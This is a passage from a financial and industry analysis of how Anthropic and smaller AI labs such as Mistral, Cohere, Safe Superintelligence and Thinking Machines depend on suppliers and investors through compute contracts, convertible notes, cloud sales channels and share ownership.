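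Amazon's $15 billion becomes available as computing capacity under the two companies' contracts reaches agreed levels. Cape Fear Advisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report, describes these milestones as deliveries by Amazon. If that is right, a delay at Amazon's data centres could leave Anthropic short of both chips and money. According to Amazon's July report, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the arrangement expires 30 months after a listing, which would be around May 2029.

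Amazon also has an unusual way to collect on its older notes. If any are still unconverted when they fall due, Anthropic must repay them in cash or, if Amazon prefers, by *set-off*, where Amazon deducts the debt from money it owes Anthropic. For example, if Amazon owes Anthropic $3 billion from sales of Claude and a $1 billion note falls due, Amazon can pay $2 billion and cancel the note.

This right is worth little to Amazon at Anthropic's current share price. At $83 a share, each dollar of the older notes converts into at least $16 of shares, so Amazon would do far better to convert than to take repayment. If the cap prevented conversion, Amazon could waive it. Set-off would become attractive if the share price fell below the conversion price, which is $5.05 at most. Amazon could then recover its money without waiting alongside other creditors, just when Anthropic badly needed cash.

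The notes Anthropic can issue to Broadcom are the largest item, but Anthropic receives no cash for them. It leases equipment from Broadcom and can issue the notes in place of rent. They carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. Over three years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.31 billion at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one. The notes would help Anthropic through a cash shortage, but it couldn't use them to switch to another supplier's equipment.

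Finally, Amazon could threaten to sell its shares. It owns 1.94 billion of them, more than the 1.127 billion in the entire public offering, so a rapid sale would probably push the price down. A lower price would hurt employees who own shares and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. It would also hurt Amazon, which makes the threat hard to believe.

These terms give suppliers ways to apply pressure, but they are not evidence that any supplier has done so. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) makes the same point about suppliers' contractual rights in general.

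### Whether the listing loosened the ties

Anthropic (2026) announced that the public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of Class N shares privately to seven companies. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Microsoft, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought the rest. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees and expenses.

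The best evidence that the listing loosened the ties between Anthropic and its suppliers is that their financing offers are now much smaller relative to Anthropic's own money. Before the listing, Amazon, Google and AMD had offered up to $40 billion of further financing, equal to almost a third of the about $131 billion Anthropic held in cash and investments. The remaining offers total $27.5 billion, equal to about a ninth of Anthropic's own funds, which have risen to about $248 billion if it had spent little of the earlier money.

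Nearly half of the private sale also counted towards financing that Google and AMD had already agreed to provide under certain conditions. Anthropic now has that money, $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD, without having to meet a revenue target or install a certain number of chips.

Anthropic may also get a higher price for its shares from investors. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had offered to value Anthropic at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The companies may have settled the price before those offers arrived, and Anthropic was also getting chips from Amazon. But a lab that can raise more than $90 billion from the public has less reason to sell shares cheaply to a supplier.

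The private sale gave more suppliers a financial interest in Anthropic. Broadcom now leases equipment to Anthropic, offers to finance the rent and owns some of its shares. The sale had little direct effect on ownership, because the seven buyers received only about 2.4% of the company, in non-voting shares. The overlapping roles of Amazon, Google and Microsoft are a greater concern. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

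Anthropic will also spend much of the money it raised from the public with the same suppliers. Its $248 billion would cover about three and a half years of bills at the current $70.7 billion a year, not counting income from customers, but its commitments total roughly $900 billion. The listing made it easier for Anthropic to pay its suppliers, but no easier to leave them.

Amazon's large stake gives it a reason to keep Anthropic running. At the offer price, its shares and unconverted notes are worth about $289 billion, much more than the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with it over ten years. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing power to win a dispute, its stake could lose far more value than Amazon gained as a supplier. Amazon also sells competing models, but they would have to become very valuable to make up for that loss.

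On balance, the listing weakened Anthropic's financial ties to its suppliers but left it about as dependent on their computing power as before. The new shares gave suppliers more to gain from Anthropic's success but almost no additional control over the company.

### Equity and access to capital at the end of 2026

*Equity and board rights* constrain Anthropic only weakly. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, no right to elect a director and no known veto over major decisions. Microsoft had no board vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but it could block a restructuring. This rating is fairly secure because Anthropic filed its investors' rights agreement and its main financing contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. It blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, but the known deletions are mostly prices, targets and quantities of computing power.

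*Access to capital* affects how much a lab can risk on all six dimensions, though it is not one of them. Suppliers' constraint on Anthropic's access was moderate before the listing and is weak now, because Anthropic could do without all $27.5 billion of their conditional financing for some time. This rating could change quickly if Anthropic's share price fell sharply while its computing bills kept rising. Selling more shares would then become expensive, and Anthropic might have to ask the same suppliers for money on their terms.

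## Anthropic's compute contracts and sales channels

Amazon and Google cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but Anthropic has promised each of them more than $100 billion for computing power. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable computing purchases, according to figures that Reuters took from a confidential draft of the prospectus and 龙 relays in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. By November 2026, its purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion. The second total may cover more kinds of contract, but Anthropic also signed its main deals with Google, Amazon, Broadcom and SpaceX between those dates.

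### Minimum payments to three clouds

Anthropic has committed to minimum spending with each of the three largest cloud companies, according to its prospectus as amended on 2 November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) divides each commitment by the length of its contract to get a yearly average.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
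| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | about $7 billion |

Zinner says Microsoft's contract ends in May 2033 and Sean says June, but the difference hardly changes the average. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed a week earlier.

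Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if it bought only $8 billion of computing a year from Amazon for ten years, it would spend $80 billion and owe about $30 billion more for computing it hadn't used.

Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. A cheaper offer from another supplier would not be grounds for ending a contract, and a disagreement over safety presumably wouldn't be either. Anthropic can move its work off a cloud at any time, but it has to keep paying.

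The Microsoft contract is slightly more flexible because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This may prove useful, since Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

The minimums also give the cloud providers a reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. Amazon's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of the $578 billion in cloud orders it reported at the end of September.

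### SpaceX's chips are easy to leave and easy to lose

Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. Under the first contracts, from May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice (SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026).

Further deals through October raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, probably in December 2026. That is more than its average annual minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either can again cancel with 90 days' notice.

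Anthropic is therefore committed to much less than $120.5 billion. If it gave notice on both sets of contracts as soon as it could, the last would end around June 2027. The seven months from December to June would cost about $22 billion at the full rate.

But SpaceXAI, which builds models that compete with Claude, can also give notice. If it did, Anthropic would have three months to replace its most expensive supplier while chips are scarce. Google has the same conflict of interest, but its contract runs until 2033.

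Anthropic also pays more for flexibility. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of capacity under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The $5 billion was about half of the bill, and much of it probably went to SpaceX, whose original fee alone was $3.75 billion a quarter.

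Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. It would have broken even in the third quarter if the short-term capacity had cost 12% less. The more expensive chips contributed to the loss, as did a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

### Broadcom's leases and the notes that replace rent

Broadcom has worked with Google on several generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, puts Anthropic's leases of Broadcom equipment at $161.2 billion. These include a five-year lease of TPU capacity for $125.2 billion, or about $25 billion a year, with the first deliveries due in 2027.

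That lease is part of Anthropic Direct, a plan to run more of Anthropic's work in data centres set up for its own use. Other companies will find the land and power and manage the buildings. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that one aim is to depend less on cloud companies that compete with Anthropic.

Broadcom does not have to finance all the equipment itself. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for a new company, which will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. The banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the equipment, and Blackstone is providing second-lien debt, which ranks behind it (Broadcom, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*, 2026).

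Broadcom also promises "residual value support" equal to the first-lien debt. Such a promise generally covers some of the lenders' loss if the equipment is worth less than they are owed. Epoch AI explains that lenders would otherwise charge more, because Anthropic has a shorter history than Broadcom and fewer sources of income. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom had already guaranteed most of the roughly $35 billion of debt in an earlier deal of this kind.

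This arrangement gives Anthropic chips that no rival cloud company controls, but it also adds a new kind of creditor. Amazon might accept late payment to protect the value of its shares in Anthropic, while a bank that owns no shares has less reason to do so.

Anthropic can issue Broadcom $42 billion of notes in place of rent, which could cover about 20 months of payments at an average rent of $25 billion a year. But certain defaults could make much of the remaining rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic has also had to put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit.

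Broadcom also needs Anthropic. KSL reports that Anthropic is likely to be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. The $63 billion financing is more than half of the $115 billion that Broadcom expects to earn from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, although the deliveries may take longer than a year.

### What a fall in demand would do

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with Anthropic than it has committed to spend with its suppliers. In the first half of 2026, businesses that pay for what they use provided about 80% of its revenue, or $13.1 billion. Kahn reports that customers had committed to $10.8 billion of future purchases at the end of June. That is about 4% of the minimums Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Most of its large customers have no long-term contract, and two customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025.

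Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, an annual rate of about $33 billion. The three clouds' minimums average $34 billion a year, so at that rate they would have taken all of its revenue. In the third quarter revenue rose to $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, and the minimums were half of that. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, stresses the slowdown, but revenue was still 47% higher than in the previous quarter.

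The yearly averages understate what Anthropic will owe in later years, because it has many other contracts and its suppliers will deliver more capacity over time. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations by the end of 2030. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the first twelve months, and the rest averages $117 billion a year.

The table below shows what would happen if revenue stayed flat or fell. Anthropic starts with the roughly $248 billion it had after its listing. Its other costs are set at $23 billion a year, their third-quarter rate excluding the donation charge.

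| Annual revenue | Shortfall in the first year | Shortfall in each later year | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (no change) | $26 billion | $72 billion | 4.1 years |
| $51 billion (down a quarter) | $43 billion | $89 billion | 3.3 years |
| $34 billion (down by half) | $60 billion | $106 billion | 2.8 years |

Anthropic could easily survive a bad year, but it would run out of cash by about the end of 2030 if its revenue stayed flat. After the first year, it would need about $140 billion in annual revenue to cover its costs, roughly twice its third-quarter pace.

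That may not be hard to reach. Third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and Mowshowitz thought growth was probably picking up again in the fourth quarter. If demand fell, Anthropic could save up to $37 billion a year by cancelling the SpaceXAI contracts, assuming the totals above include them in full, and the Broadcom notes would postpone some of the rent.

Because most of these bills are fixed, Anthropic is also worse off by nearly the full amount of any revenue it gives up, for example by holding back a model it considers unsafe.

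Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, which it estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity it receives. It excludes this estimate from its table of obligations, so the later shortfalls could be larger.

### Four kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. It built software that assigns each piece of work to a suitable chip, so it can treat the capacity it rents from different suppliers as one pool. If Amazon has a shortage, for example, Anthropic can move some customer requests to Google's chips.

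Claude already runs on both Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, so Anthropic is less vulnerable to failures at any one supplier and can use the cheapest chip for each job. It can also credibly threaten to buy TPUs instead of Trainium.

In return, Anthropic has to adapt its software to four kinds of chip and check that each model gives equivalent results on every kind used to serve customers. It has to repeat some of this work for every new model and chip generation. Anthropic says the software took "years of significant investment" but has not published the cost. A smaller lab might reasonably use one kind of chip and put its engineers' time into research instead.

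Little public evidence shows how much the strategy saves. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned just over $2 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. In the third quarter it earned $1.72, although expensive short-term capacity probably explains most of the drop.

Using four kinds of chip also does not give Anthropic four independent sources. Nvidia's chips are the easiest to find elsewhere, because many companies rent them out, including smaller clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda. Amazon designs Trainium itself, so Anthropic could not easily get it from another supplier.

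Anthropic's dependence on TPUs is growing fastest. The $125.2 billion Broadcom lease and the purchases planned for 2028 to 2031 total at least $250 billion, not counting any TPUs Anthropic uses under its Google Cloud contract. Google could not simply switch off chips that Anthropic leases from another company. But Anthropic would still rely on Google, a rival, to keep improving the design, and moving that much work to other chips would take a long time.

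### Selling through the clouds

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The share of its revenue coming through these marketplaces rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, then fell to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic's sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds came to about $2.16 billion in 2025. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. These fees were less than 8% of Anthropic's total revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue up to a cap, including revenue from sales Microsoft had no part in.

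The fees Anthropic pays cloud providers have grown with its sales. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If 44% of that, or $14.6 billion, came through the cloud providers and their average fee was still 16%, Anthropic paid them about $2.3 billion in fees.

When Anthropic sells its models through a cloud provider, it generally still has its own contract with the customer. It counts the full price as revenue and the provider's fee as an expense. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require it, because Anthropic sets the price and is responsible for the service. The dispute affects comparisons of the two labs' sales, but Anthropic's argument is also evidence of its independence, because a company that only supplied models for Amazon to resell would have less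 control over prices.

The cloud providers still have some influence because they collect customers' payments. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, 60% of which was due through Amazon or Google, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with one of the cloud providers, or a delay there, could leave Anthropic short of cash even if its customers had paid on time.

The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. They handle the payments, so they presumably know which of their customers buy Claude and how much each spends. Anthropic warns investors that this knowledge could affect how the cloud companies allocate computing power and how hard they promote Claude. A cloud company could, for instance, offer its own model at a discount to the customers who spend the most on Claude.

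If one cloud provider stopped selling Claude, its customers could still buy it from Anthropic or another cloud. Some would probably choose a different model to avoid changing suppliers, so Anthropic would lose some sales, but it could still reach most of the market.

### What the partners can do with Claude

No published term gives Amazon, Google or Microsoft a right to train Claude further, or to use its weights to build their own models. They run Claude on their machines for their cloud customers. Zinner reports that they also buy access for their own staff and products. Microsoft's Copilot is one such product.

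A paying customer has a weaker claim on a model than Microsoft has as OpenAI's licensee. As far as the published terms show, Anthropic would therefore be freer than OpenAI to withdraw a flawed model everywhere, though it might still owe its partners notice or compensation.

There is less evidence on Anthropic's compute contracts and sales channels than on its shares. The exhibits to its prospectus include several financing agreements and a chip lease, but Rijo's list of them contains no hosting or marketplace contract with any of the three cloud providers. Those contracts could contain rights that neither side has announced.

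Serving customers from a partner's data centre also carries a risk that no licence can remove, because Anthropic has to place a working copy of Claude there. Encryption and access controls can keep the partner's staff away from the weights, but Anthropic has to rely on those protections in buildings that its competitors own.

### The dispute with the Department of War

In early 2026, the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

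Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so if they had followed the announcement literally, Anthropic would have lost its main suppliers of computing power and nearly half of its sales. The formal designation was narrower and applied to the use of Claude in work for the Department of War.

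Microsoft, Google and Amazon all kept selling Claude to their other customers. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could offer Claude to everyone except the department, and Google and Amazon took a similar position on work unrelated to defence. Microsoft also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the designation.

Google's and Amazon's spending is better evidence of their attitude toward Anthropic than their statements are. Google signed its hosting contract with Anthropic in March 2026 and agreed to buy about $10 billion of its shares. Amazon signed its $110 billion contract in April and bought another $5 billion of shares. A partner that wanted to punish Anthropic, or expected the government to ruin it, would be unlikely to make these deals within two months of the dispute.

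But the three companies also had a financial interest in supporting Anthropic. They owned shares in it, sold it computing power and earned fees on its sales. They also had reason to oppose a rule that would let the government decide which suppliers they could deal with. Their conduct shows they would tolerate a decision by Anthropic that cost them some defence business, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if a decision threatened much more of their income.

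A broader order, if upheld in court, would have forced each company to give up either Anthropic or its military contracts. Anthropic's contracts might have entitled it to compensation, but compensation would not have replaced the chips in the meantime. The government could therefore pressure Anthropic through its compute partners even if the partners had no wish to interfere.

### Anthropic's other ratings at the end of 2026

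| Dimension | Constraint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute sourcing | Moderate | Several large suppliers, but the biggest would be hard to replace quickly |
| Intellectual-property rights | Weak, with low confidence | Partners host and buy the models, with no known right to develop them |
| Revenue sharing | Weak | Fees only on sales made through the clouds |
| Distribution | Moderate | Clouds bring in about 44% of revenue, but Anthropic also sells directly |
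| Exit options | Moderate | No known veto over a sale or merger, but the minimum payments make leaving expensive |

The compute rating is the least clear-cut because of SpaceXAI. At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceXAI could receive about half of Anthropic's computing spending in the coming year. It probably supplies a smaller share of the computing power, since short-term capacity costs more. If SpaceXAI gave notice in early 2027, Anthropic could not replace all of that capacity in 90 days.

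But Anthropic could probably keep operating. It spends much more on computing for research than on answering customers' requests, according to Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026. It could move chips from research to serving customers and keep most of its income, though this would delay its next models. If customer demand grew to fill most of its capacity, it would lose this option and the constraint would become strong.

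## Smaller labs: Mistral, Cohere, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

OpenAI and Anthropic have some protection because Microsoft and Amazon would each lose a lot of money if either lab failed. Smaller labs have much less. Some people think small labs are freer anyway, because no backer owns enough of them to pressure them. Others think they are weaker, because any one supplier could halt their work while losing little revenue.

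Four smaller labs with different backers are a useful test of independence: Mistral in Paris, Cohere in Toronto, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco. Nvidia owns shares in all four. There is less evidence about them than about Anthropic, because they have published few of their contracts and none has had a public dispute with a supplier.

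### Mistral and Microsoft change places

In February 2024 Mistral, then less than a year old, signed a partnership with Microsoft that resembled OpenAI's but was much smaller. Mistral agreed to use Microsoft's Azure cloud and to offer its flagship commercial models there, and Microsoft bought €15 million of convertible bonds.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that the deal gave Microsoft no material influence over Mistral. The bonds would convert into less than 1% of Mistral, with no board seat or veto. Azure supplied a fairly small part of the computing power Mistral had under contract. Mistral could also sell its models elsewhere, and already did so on Amazon's cloud.

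By July 2026 Microsoft had become Mistral's customer for computing power. It agreed to spend billions of dollars on capacity in Mistral's European data centres (Dastin, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*) and took no new stake. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) also announced that they would pursue business customers together and that Microsoft had added a Mistral model to Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI assistants.

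In 2024 Microsoft could have pressured Mistral by withholding chips. Now it could do so by renting less of Mistral's capacity, which would leave Mistral with data centres to pay for. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, declined to give details of the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how soon Microsoft could leave it.

### Mistral's owners

ASML, Mistral's largest known outside shareholder, does not supply it with computing power. The Dutch company, whose machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for about 11% of the lab (ASML, 2025). It also got a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, a role it described as advisory.

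A year later the electronics maker Samsung led a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists more than 20 investors, including ASML and Nvidia. The investors together bought about 14% of the company, so Samsung's new stake must be smaller. According to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026), one co-lead was a fund that the European Commission set up so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

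None of these investors is known to have a veto. In 2024 one group of shareholders held an absolute majority of the votes. The CMA redacted their names, but they were presumably the founders. They may have lost that majority in the two large funding rounds since then.

### Whether owning data centres frees Mistral

Mistral used an $830 million loan from seven banks to install 13,800 Nvidia chips in a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, calls it a limited-recourse loan, which generally lets lenders claim the equipment and the income it earns but little else. If the project failed, Mistral could lose the chips but keep its models.

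The new chips brought Mistral's capacity to 44 megawatts (MW). It wants 200 MW by the end of 2027 and 1,000 MW by 2030. If the loan had paid for all 44 MW, each megawatt would have cost about $19 million. At that price, expanding from 44 MW to 200 MW would cost $2.9 billion, which Mistral could just about pay from its latest funding round of about $3.4 billion. Expanding from 44 MW to 1,000 MW would cost $18 billion. Both estimates are probably too low, because the loan paid for only some of the existing capacity.

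To help raise this money, Mistral sells computing power that it has not built yet. Customers commit for around five years and cannot leave early, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first five buyers were the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts.

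Mistral can show its lenders some income that lasts about as long as the equipment, whereas most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract. But ASML's order is weaker evidence of demand than the other orders, because ASML also owns part of Mistral.

Mistral has also come to depend more on the French state. The state is a customer through Caisse des Dépôts and the armed forces, and its investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral and lent part of the $830 million. If Mistral refused a military request, as Anthropic did in early 2026, the government would have several ways to put pressure on it besides cancelling an order.

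Nvidia has a different kind of influence over Mistral. It can't easily switch off chips that Mistral has already installed, but Mistral's plans depend on getting many more. The US government could also interrupt the supply. In June 2026 it paused foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and a similar order on chips would stop Mistral's expansion even if Nvidia wanted to sell.

On balance, owning data centres has made Mistral freer. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's service and may sell a rival model. A bank that lends to Mistral mostly cares whether it makes its payments, so the bank has little reason to object if Mistral delays a model or turns down a customer, provided Mistral can afford to. Owning is riskier in a downturn, though, because Mistral now owes money on equipment it would once have rented.

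Mistral also gains independence by publishing the weights of some models, including Medium 3.5, which customers can run and adapt on their own machines. Microsoft can build on these models too, but it has no special claim to them. The drawback is that Mistral cannot withdraw the weights once they are published, even if it finds a dangerous flaw.

### Cohere's customers bring their own chips

Cohere sells only to businesses and often runs its models on their premises, according to OODA Loop. Customers with on-premises models supply the chips to run them, so Cohere needs computing power mainly for training and for the customers it hosts itself.

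If a cloud company cut Cohere off, a bank that ran Cohere's model in its own data centre could keep using it. Cohere would fall behind on its next model but would keep much of its current income, which very few labs could do. The drawback, as with Mistral's open models, is that Cohere's models run on machines it does not control, so it would have to ask each customer to replace a faulty model.

For years no single investor in Cohere stood out. When the company raised $500 million in August 2025, at a valuation of $6.8 billion, two venture capital firms led the round. The other investors included Nvidia, its competitor AMD, the software company Salesforce and Canadian pension funds.

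That changed in 2026 with Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns the supermarket chain Lidl and was a major shareholder in the German AI company Aleph Alpha. In April, Schwarz promised $600 million of financing when Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced a partnership (Fortune, 2026). The two labs signed a merger agreement in September. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

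Schwarz will also supply computing power through its cloud business, StackIT, and is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). This is a common kind of compute partnership, but Schwarz, unlike Microsoft or Google, is not known for building frontier models of its own, so it has less to gain from holding Cohere back.

The size of Schwarz's stake is unclear. In October 2026 Cohere began a funding round of up to $5 billion, at a valuation of $20.5 billion before the new money, according to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026). If Cohere raises the full $5 billion, $600 million would buy about 2.4% of the company. But the headline of dpa-AFX's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) puts the investment in the billions, and $2 billion would buy about 8%. Schwarz should also receive Cohere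 shares in exchange for its stake in Aleph Alpha.

The Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion in the same round for a stake of roughly 4.5%. Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and to invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030. Over four years, that is $300 million a year, more than the $240 million that 中财网 reported in September as Cohere's annual recurring revenue.

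Canada set fewer conditions on its earlier support. Cohere planned to use federal funding for a data centre run with CoreWeave, an American company, and its contract did not require a Canadian supplier, according to Unpublished's *Cohere Is Canada’s Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (2025). The head of a Canadian cloud company called this "just ridiculous". The newer commitments look like a response to such criticism.

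So a government with under 5% of the shares may limit Cohere more than any of its commercial backers do. In its merger announcement, Cohere (2026) also promised "unique governance safeguards" related to digital sovereignty. If these safeguards let Canada or Germany block a sale to a foreign buyer, they would strongly limit Cohere's exit options.

### Safe Superintelligence has nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, founded SSI with two colleagues in June 2024. They said they would work directly towards a safe superintelligence and release no products before achieving it. The lab had no revenue in July 2026, and its LinkedIn page listed 33 people, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026).

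Two of the six dimensions hardly apply to SSI, because it has no revenue to share and no customers to reach. Nobody can threaten its sales or rush it into a launch. If SSI spent another year checking a model, it would have to pay for wages and computing but would lose no income.

However, a lab without income depends on investors' money, so it is independent only until it next needs to raise some. SSI has raised money successfully so far, with a total of $7 billion by July 2026, according to PitchBook figures cited by 智东西. In 2025 it was secure enough to turn down Meta's offer to buy it, CNBC reported. Daniel Gross, one of the founders, then left for Meta, which suggests that a lab can still lose important people after refusing to sell.

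Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in SSI in 2025, Reuters reported, and SSI did most of its work on Google's TPU chips. In July 2026 Nvidia made a much larger investment. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, calls it a substantial stake and reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months. The companies did not publish the amount, but several news organisations put it at $5 billion.

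If Nvidia paid $5 billion at SSI's last reported valuation of about $32 billion, it got about 13.5% of the lab and supplied more than 40% of all the money SSI has raised.

SSI's change of chips is the best evidence of practical independence among the four labs. Alphabet owned part of SSI and supplied most of its computing power, but could not stop it from getting most of its new capacity elsewhere. If SSI keeps its TPUs and all the new capacity comes from Nvidia, Google's share of SSI's computing power will fall to about a tenth. SSI could switch more easily because it had no customers. A lab with millions of users would have had to keep its service running while it rewrote its software for the new chips.

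Nvidia asked to see SSI's work before investing. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) reports that the lab gave it access to research that very few outsiders had seen. Without sales to point to, SSI had little else to show an investor. The two companies will also use SSI's ideas to develop Nvidia's present and future computing systems. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither Nvidia nor SSI has said what stops Nvidia from using what it learned from SSI in its dealings with those labs.

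More computing power will also make the money run out sooner. SSI does not publish its costs, but if it had been spending $500 million a year on computing, Nvidia's $5 billion would have covered ten years. With ten times the capacity at the same prices, the money would last one year.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI might soon show its first product. Revenue from products would make SSI less dependent on its next investor, but the lab could then lose customers if it delayed a release.

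### What Nvidia got from Thinking Machines

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines after leaving OpenAI. In 2025 the lab raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion from investors including Nvidia and AMD.

In March 2026 Nvidia and Thinking Machines announced a larger deal. The lab would install at least 1 gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027, and Nvidia had made what the companies called a significant investment, without disclosing the amount. In *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, 余 (2026) sees the SSI deal as a repeat of this strategy, in which Nvidia ties frontier labs to its chips by offering them both money and computing power.

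The only right the companies described publicly was to work together on training and serving systems designed for Nvidia's hardware. They announced no board seat, veto, model licence or promise to use only Nvidia's chips, though any of these could still be in the contract. The Information reported in 2025 that Murati's vote outweighs those of all the other directors together, so Nvidia would have trouble controlling the board even with a seat.

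The joint engineering may restrict Thinking Machines more than a board seat would, because each year of shared work makes it more expensive to leave Nvidia. This is another case of the hold-up problem. But many cloud companies rent out Nvidia's chips, so the lab could change its cloud provider more easily than its chips.

Paying for the capacity is a bigger problem. OpenAI's contract with Oracle works out to about $13 billion a year for each gigawatt. At that price, the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised in 2025 would pay for less than two months of one gigawatt. The lab will therefore need much more money from investors or lenders, who can ask for rights that Nvidia did not get or did not want.

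### xAI built its own computing power and lost its separate existence

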